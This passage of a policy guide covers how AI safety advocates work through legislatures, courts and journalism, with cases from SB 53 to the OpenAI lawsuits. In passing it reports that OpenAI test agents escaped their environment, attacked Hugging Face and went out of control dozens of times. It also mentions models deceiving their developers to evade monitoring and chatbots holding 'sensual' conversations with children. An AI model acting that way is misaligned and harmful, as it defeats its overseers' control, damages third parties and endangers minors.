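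The state Senate passed the bill easily in May, before most of the industry's opposition had formed. OpenAI, Google and Meta then opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee removed the new office and the criminal penalties for false statements. It also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the amended bill.

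Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He was also concerned that the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The objection about size seems unlikely to have been decisive, because a year later he signed a law whose main duties fell only on the largest companies.

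That law, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill on whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. In July, after an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended a focus on transparency, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. Lawmakers in other states were also moving away from SB 1047's approach. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed the bills that followed it and found that those in California, New York and Michigan all required major developers to publish safety protocols, with less emphasis on liability.

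Wiener made two main concessions in the final months: he limited the full duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and he dropped the requirement for third-party audits, which would have started in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
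|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Cost and computing power of the model | Computing power, and company revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
| Core duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
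| Maximum penalty | Linked to the cost of training the model | $1 million per violation |

Wiener probably made more difference than anyone else, since few legislators would have returned to the subject within months of a veto. The sponsoring groups helped with drafting and organised support in both years. But the governor's veto blocked a bill that both chambers had passed, so an adviser in his office may have had more influence in September 2024 than any legislator. Anthropic's staff also had influence in both years because lawmakers wanted at least one frontier company to say that the rules were workable.

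The law took effect in January 2026, and its first year has provided more evidence about disclosure than about punishment. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make this accusation because companies now have to publish their frameworks and follow them. Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November, still considered basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, so its value depends heavily on the people who read that evidence. A specialist who joins the state's emergency services office now could help set practices that last for years.

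Its clearest effect so far is that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and a 2026 federal draft borrowed much of its structure, though not every definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft left out one kind of incident that the state laws cover, in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring.

### Congress and the White House accord

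Federal policy changed later, in large part because Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to that announcement in April 2026. Until then the White House had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws. On 2 June the president ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The government and the leading companies agreed on a version in August, but according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, officials did not publish it, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about that.

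Members of Congress who had bill text ready could use the same opportunity. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Within seven weeks they turned its core into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

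The main dispute was over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption clauses made it do more harm than good. ArcaMax reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed its effect on the states. The July bill was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

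*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a basic design shared by the three leading proposals. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who does the testing and how much the government can require. By early December, none of them would override stronger state laws.

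| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, limits on the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
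| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The disappearance of preemption suggests that state laws and the groups defending them had some influence, although the Democrats' victory in November may explain as much of the change. The move towards tougher text has also reduced support. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

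None of the three is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were publicly pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. An aide can therefore do excellent work on a bill for a year and see no vote. Some of that work is reused in the text of the next bill, as happened in California.

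On 29 September, without going through Congress, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open turning the steps into law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the meeting that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion.

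The accord had no deadlines until December, when the president's AI task force agreed on some with the companies. Each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by the end of January, but the companies promised only to aim for a board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

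Wiener gave up outside audits to get SB 53 signed, and the task force later obtained them as a promise that no court can enforce. Its few officials got in about two months what California's legislators had failed to get in two years, but this president or the next could drop the promise without a vote. The officials' posts also depend on the president's favor, so it is hard to plan a career around getting one.

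### What access is worth

In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether political donations help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. They worked with a liberal advocacy group that was seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices. Everyone who would attend had donated to political campaigns, but the researchers randomly varied whether each office learned this or heard only that the attendees were local constituents. Offices offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff 12.5 percent of the time when they were told the attendees were donors, compared with 2.4 percent when they were told only that they were constituents.

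Random assignment makes it hard to explain the gap by anything other than the word "donor". But the counts are small, about three offices against eight, and they measure meetings, not votes. Seven in eight offices did not offer even donors a senior meeting. For an advocate without donors, the result is mostly a reason to value junior staff, who are much easier to meet.

Political contacts are also worth money. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue on average when that senator left office. Their revenue did not recover, and earlier trends can't account for the drop. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Revenue isn't the same as influence, since clients may overestimate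 what a connection does for them. Still, the finding suggests that an aide's career capital is partly tied to one politician, and that technical expertise or contacts in several offices will last longer.

Congressional staff matter partly because they tell members of Congress what voters think, and they are often wrong. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about a hundred senior staff in a study published in 2019. They compared staff guesses about opinion in their districts and states with estimates based on large polls, on five issues that included gun background checks and limits on carbon dioxide. The guesses were systematically wrong, and more so among aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information. Only a small minority of the staff invited took part, and the survey did not ask about AI.

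Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, so advocates could show members the polls, but experiments testing this approach have had mixed results. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent New Mexico legislators survey results from their own districts in 2008, and those who received them voted more in line with local opinion. Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered similar information to a much larger group of state and local officials, but few looked at it, and the officials' perceptions of public opinion did not improve. An aide who can show the member a poll at the right moment has an advantage over an outsider who emails it.

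The fullest public account of briefing lawmakers on AI comes from Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI. She reported in 2025 that between late 2024 and May of that year she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, about a third of them members of the House of Commons, and that very few were up to date on AI or its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A small team without famous experts can therefore get meetings and signatures, but her account can't establish what the meetings changed, because she had no comparison group, lawmakers who accept an invitation are probably more open to persuasion, and signing a statement requires little commitment.

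### Industry money in the 2026 elections

Companies that dislike an AI bill can also try to unseat the legislators who write it. They do this mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

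A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million. By late June, safety-minded groups had spent nearly $28 million and Leading the Future's side $22 million, according to figures Rogelberg cites. The contest was therefore partly between the allies of rival AI companies, and an advocate who sides with Public First has to expect questions about whose interests the network serves.

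Both sides spent the most on Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan after sponsoring the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of spending for him by Public First and its allies range from about $13 million to $19 million, because trackers count different groups and dates. Bores finished second in the June primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg.

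The result is weak evidence that the attack worked, because Lasher had been the favorite, had cosponsored the same law, and promised to pursue similar rules. A lawyer at Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks raised his profile, though Encode campaigns for the laws he supported. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also describes how the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He won his race for the state senate while campaigning against AI industry money.

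Leading the Future became more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

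Win rates are a poor way to judge this kind of spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake advertised that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the money in those races came from crypto, so the results are a weak test of whether voters punish candidates for taking AI money.

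Spending of this kind can succeed without winning a seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that it is partly a signal to other politicians that leading a push for regulation without the industry's input will make them a target. If the signal works, politicians will decide not to introduce some bills, and election results won't show that effect. Lasher cosponsored the same law as Bores, but the industry did not target him in the same way, KERA News (2026) reported. Supporting an AI safety bill may therefore carry little risk, but its best-known author can face millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

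## Law: lawsuits, court briefs and public prosecutors

A lawyer doesn't need a reputation or a large audience to get a response. Once somebody files a claim against a company in the proper form, the company has to answer it or lose by default. The judge has to rule on it, whereas congressional leaders can leave a bill without a vote for as long as they like. Each side can also force the other to hand over documents and testify under oath.

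State attorneys general, who enforce their states' laws, have more choice and can ignore an advocate's letter. Elon Musk asked California's attorney general for permission to sue OpenAI in the state's name, and in March 2025 a federal judge noted that Musk had received no reply. But attorneys general can demand a company's documents before they sue.

### Five legal jobs

Lawyers for injured people usually work for a share of any award, often about a third, so they look for a serious injury and a defendant who can pay. They owe their duty to the client, not a cause, so if a company offers a bereaved parent a confidential settlement, the parent decides whether to take it, even if a trial would have told the public more.

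Public-interest litigators often start with a legal question and then look for a client whose case raises it. Donors pay their salaries, so they can sue to change a company's practices even when there is little money to win. They may spend years on one case.

Someone who files an amicus brief makes an argument in a case without being a party to it. A brief takes weeks instead of years, but the judge can refuse or ignore it, and the filer can't demand documents or appeal.

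Lawyers for regulators and attorneys general open investigations, write subpoenas and negotiate terms. They can rarely discuss an open investigation, and an elected or appointed superior decides whether to sue. The teams can be small. The California Department of Justice sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the front page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists only eight lawyers besides the attorney general.

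In-house counsel advise a company before it acts. They see contracts, incident reports and test results that outsiders would need a subpoena to get, and they can object to a release before it hurts anybody.

### Why in-house counsel rarely speak publicly

In-house counsel must keep what they learn through that access confidential. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which most states follow in some form, forbids lawyers to reveal information about their work for a client without the client's consent. The client is the company, so a sympathetic colleague can't give that consent. The duty continues after lawyers leave, and they generally can't represent someone who is suing the company over a matter they worked on there.

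The American Bar Association's model rule on confidentiality lets a lawyer disclose what is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury. A lawyer who thinks an AI model has a 5 percent chance of contributing to a disaster probably couldn't rely on that exception. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has a narrower exception that covers only criminal acts likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and releasing a risky AI model may not be a crime. Whistleblower protection laws don't clearly override a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

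An in-house lawyer can raise concerns about AI within the company, as far up as the board. The lawyer may also have a lot of discretion over how strictly the company interprets a vague legal duty, such as the requirement in California's SB 53 that a developer follow its own safety framework. Good advice of this kind leaves no public record, so there is very little evidence of how often it changes a decision.

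### From client to judgment

A lawsuit needs a client with standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute. In federal court, this requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The complaint must also make a claim that the law recognises. If it survives a motion to dismiss, the two sides enter discovery, where they exchange documents and question witnesses. Most cases that get this far settle, and the rest end in a judgment.

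A lawsuit can change a company's conduct well before the case ends. Bad publicity from the filing may lead the company to alter its product within days. A judge's refusal to dismiss the case makes it more expensive to defend and encourages other people to sue. Discovery can expose what managers knew, although judges often let companies keep the documents confidential. A settlement can require changes to a product, but its terms bind only the parties and are often secret. The plaintiff usually needs a court order to force a change on an unwilling company.

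Musk's suit against OpenAI had effects even though he lost. Musk, an early donor who now runs a competitor, sued in August 2024 over its plan to become a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that he had no standing for several claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She called his chances a toss-up on the central claim, that his donations had created a charitable trust, and offered an early trial. According to the Daily Journal, she let a jury decide OpenAI's argument that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury agreed with OpenAI in May 2026 after two hours, so it never decided whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose.

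By then the case had made a good deal of information public. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's governance, uses discovery from the case to describe a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another board member all held personal stakes in Cerebras. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine the chief executive's dealings.

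### Harms that have not happened yet

Musk sued too late, but a lawsuit over a future AI catastrophe would probably be premature. In her March order, Gonzalez Rogers quoted a Supreme Court case requiring plaintiffs to show that a threatened injury is "certainly impending". Nobody can show that a loss of control over AI meets that standard. Federal courts are also reluctant to hear complaints about a danger that everyone shares equally.

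Negligence claims have a similar problem, because they normally require damage that has already occurred. Even then, the company can argue that a user's own choices caused the harm. The threat of damages is also weak for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The prospect of being sued gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster costing a hundred times its value than one that would just bankrupt it.

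Public officials can avoid some of these obstacles. California's attorney general can sue over an unfair or deceptive business practice without having lost any money, which a private plaintiff can't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against practices that are merely "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers. Officials who want to prevent a catastrophe still have to describe it as a wrong that existing law covers, which is much easier after an actual incident.

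### The Character.AI suits

Families suing Character.AI, which let users talk with chatbots playing fictional characters, had concrete rather than speculative injuries. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with one of the bots. In September 2025 the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta sued in Colorado, alleging that she had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and that the company had alerted nobody.

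Garcia's suit did more to change the law. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The Peraltas and other families could then sue knowing that similar claims had survived a motion to dismiss. Their suits added evidence that Setzer's death wasn't an isolated case.

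The company announced new protections for minors around the time Garcia sued, and added a separate model for teenagers and parental controls over the following months. In October 2025, six weeks after the Colorado suit, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The suits were not the only pressure behind that decision. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The FTC had demanded information from it in September, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots.

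In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with families in several states. The settlements ended the cases before a trial or an appeal could decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech or as a product. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants to compete with its other creditors. A lawyer for injured people can therefore win a case and still collect little.

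### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and have a public benefit corporation run everything, while the nonprofit would keep some shares and do charitable work. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

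Advocates first tried to stop this through Musk's lawsuit. Encode (2024) filed an amicus brief urging the court to block the plan, with support from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The judge accepted the brief but didn't cite it when she refused the injunction. In April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked to file another for twelve former OpenAI employees. The employees accused the company of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it (Goldman, 2025).

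This time the judge refused, writing in a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025) that the employees' brief made factual assertions and didn't help with the legal issues. Encode had written about the public interest, which a judge has to weigh when deciding on an injunction. The employees described what OpenAI's leaders had promised them, but she was now deciding only whether Musk's complaint was legally sufficient. Their evidence might have been valuable at trial.

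The attorneys general of California and Delaware were a better audience for such evidence because they supervise charities. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* explains that their standing to challenge the plan, unlike Musk's, was never in doubt. In April 2025 a coalition sent them Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. It argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits humanity, not to build it. According to Fortune, the more than 30 signatories included Hinton and nine former OpenAI employees.

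On 5 May, eighteen days after the date on the letter, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to oppose the revised plan. The coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) compares the result with what came before.

| | Earlier structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
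|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Approves safety and security decisions, appoints the company's directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the value grows tenfold |

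The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets unusually specific conditions. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and California can take disputes to a state court.

Both attorneys general were already scrutinizing OpenAI when the advocates sent their letter. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letter, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, described an investigation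 of a year and a half, which would have started around spring 2024. Jennings's office credits the May reversal to pressure from the two attorneys general. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's competitors and Musk's suit also put pressure on the company.

The case that advocates influenced the terms is stronger. After the reversal, Not For Private Gain (2025) sent a second letter pointing out how little OpenAI had said about what nonprofit control would mean. The coalition says the October conditions address many, but far from all, of the concerns in that letter. But Jennings had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, who might have found the same gaps. The advocates probably made a strong set of conditions somewhat more likely. The lawyers in the two offices had more influence, since their superiors could go to court to block the deal.

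People also disagree about how much the conditions are worth. The nonprofit and the company have nearly the same board members, and one critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory". The committee has made at least some use of its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites testimony from Musk's trial in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing one, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

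### Investigations by California and the FTC

The conditions didn't prevent a serious failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued the company on 16 November.

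California is suing OpenAI under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not under the restructuring agreement. The state wants civil penalties and an order to fix the danger. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The court hasn't tested these allegations, but if the last one is right, prosecutors can need months of further litigation to get the documents they subpoena.

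The FTC's investigation covers more than one company. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported it a day after the same companies' leaders signed the voluntary accord at the White House. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy in demands of more than 50 pages each, according to an unnamed source cited in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

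The agency uses these demands to gather evidence, and they don't show that either company broke the law. But they let the agency's lawyers influence which questions a frontier company has to answer. The accord's auditors will work for the companies that hire them, while the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands. The FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive practices, so it is better placed to punish a false claim about safeguards than to decide whether a company should train a dangerous model.

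### Law against safety advocates

People who oppose safety measures can also sue. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement among competitors that reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

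The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, alleging that competitors behaved alike isn't enough. But if there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as necessary for public safety. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. An executive who wants a slowdown therefore takes less legal risk by lobbying for a law than by negotiating with rivals.

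The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing limits with competitors. It may also affect employees, because the plaintiffs cite a July 2026 statement, signed by senior staff at several companies, as evidence that the coordination began months before the essay.

Companies can also use discovery against their critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. Calvin said the company wanted his private communications about SB 53 and those with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk's case in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode denied taking money from Musk.

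Even a legitimate subpoena can take a small group weeks to answer and leave it with a large legal bill. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers refused to cover his group after OpenAI subpoenaed it. An amicus brief is cheap to write, but a group that files one should budget for its own lawyer.

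## Journalism: reporting, opinion and independent media

A litigant or an attorney general has the legal power to demand a company's documents, but a journalist has to find someone willing to hand them over. Journalists can still get results much faster than courts. In May 2024 a news article exposed an OpenAI policy that had kept former staff quiet for years, and the company dropped it six days later.

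### Reporters and commentators

News reporters publish what they can show to be true, and most large newsrooms require them to stay independent of the causes they cover. The New York Times, for example, bars its newsroom staff from giving money to candidates or marching for public causes. A reporter under such rules can't sign an open letter on AI or urge readers to support a bill. Reporters can still choose which stories to pitch, whom to call and which questions to keep asking, though an editor has to approve most of these choices.

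Columnists may argue for a position, and people who write newsletters or make videos may too. These independent writers and video makers don't need an editor's permission, but they usually don't have a newsroom's lawyers or fact-checkers, which matters when a company threatens to sue.

Journalists influence decisions in four ways. Exposure, or publishing what a company or government kept hidden, can force a response within days. Agenda setting gets more people to discuss a subject, whatever they think about it. Explanation helps people understand a subject, including legislators' aides who have an hour to prepare for a hearing. Persuasion changes what people think somebody should do. Reporters work mainly through exposure and agenda setting, and commentators through persuasion, though both also explain.

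*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published after he left OpenAI, shows that commentary can reach both a large audience and senior officials. 80,000 Hours estimates that it drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks, and that video adaptations drew millions more views. The New York Times columnist Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about it at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat that he had read the report. Few writers on AI risk reach a reader with that much power. But critics complained that many people took the scenario as a warning about losing to China, which was not its main point, and nobody has traced any of Vance's decisions to it.

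### The investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements

An investigation usually starts with a source and ends with follow-up stories, and the reporter makes choices at every stage. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, described how she reported the OpenAI story, so its stages are unusually easy to trace.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, resigned in mid-May 2024. Former employees said almost nothing about why. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that departing staff faced an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned.

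A reporter with sources in that position has to decide whether to promise anonymity, which protects them but makes their motives harder for readers to judge. Kokotajlo could confirm the story under his own name because he had refused to sign. TIME's article *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

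**Documents** matter because a company can dismiss a former employee's account as a grudge, but it can't dismiss its own letters that way. Piper had seen the agreement before her first article for Vox, and she had hundreds of pages of documents by the second. Vox reproduced the most important ones. Publishing documents lets readers check the story, but the wording or format of a leaked page may reveal who leaked it.

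**Verification** includes checking what a document means as well as whether it is genuine. Piper asked four specialists in employment and labour law whether the terms were normal, and one called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". She then read the incorporation papers OpenAI had cited as its authority and found that Sam Altman had signed them.

Before publishing, a reporter gives the subject a chance to respond, which journalists call the **right of reply**. More notice helps to catch errors, but it also gives a company time to publish its own version first. OpenAI did not comment in time for Piper's first article. It later told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered that the statement "reflects reality."

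Reporters have to choose between publishing the main finding early and waiting for the full story. Piper published early, and Altman responded that he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. This gave her a specific claim to check, and her second article compared it with documents he had signed.

| Date in May 2024 | Events |
|---|---|
| 17 | Vox publishes the first article |
| 18 | Altman apologises and says the company is changing its exit documents |
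| 22 | Vox publishes the second article. Executives answer questions from staff, and OpenAI says it will drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers |
| 23 | OpenAI writes to former employees, promising not to cancel vested equity and releasing most of them from the clauses |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes the staff meeting, and CNBC (2024) saw the letter to former employees.

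The reversal was incomplete. OpenAI kept the clauses that bound both sides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A forum post, *OpenAI Fallout*, pointed out that the company might not have written to everyone, and that anyone still bound by the contract couldn't say so. OpenAI had also told one former employee that he couldn't take part in future share sales unless he signed, and shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can't sell them. Vox noted that OpenAI had not firmly promised to stop making this threat.

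The articles almost certainly made OpenAI change the policy sooner, though it might have done so without them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had noticed the provision about a month earlier. But the provision dated from 2019, and that spring the company was still giving departing employees seven days to sign. The second article probably also made the change broader, since Altman's first apology did not include a general release.

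This removed a financial penalty for criticising OpenAI but did not change how the company builds or tests its models. The value of the change therefore depends on what former employees have said since then.

### Meta's chatbot rules

A Reuters investigation in August 2025 had an effect before it was published. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. When Reuters asked about this, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed it.

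Senator Josh Hawley cited the article when he opened an investigation the day after it appeared. Two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or talk with them about self-harm. In September, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from Meta and several other companies. Meta's removal of the passages is the clearest effect of the article, because Meta itself linked the removal to the reporter's questions. The commission had other reasons to act, including the lawsuits against Character.AI.

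In both cases the reporter reported on a written rule that managers could delete within days and that few people would defend in public. Concerns about losing control of AI rarely involve such a rule. A reporter who wants similar results on catastrophic risk would do well to look for a specific document, such as one showing that a company skipped a test or did not build a safeguard it had promised.

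### Experiments on news and opinion pieces

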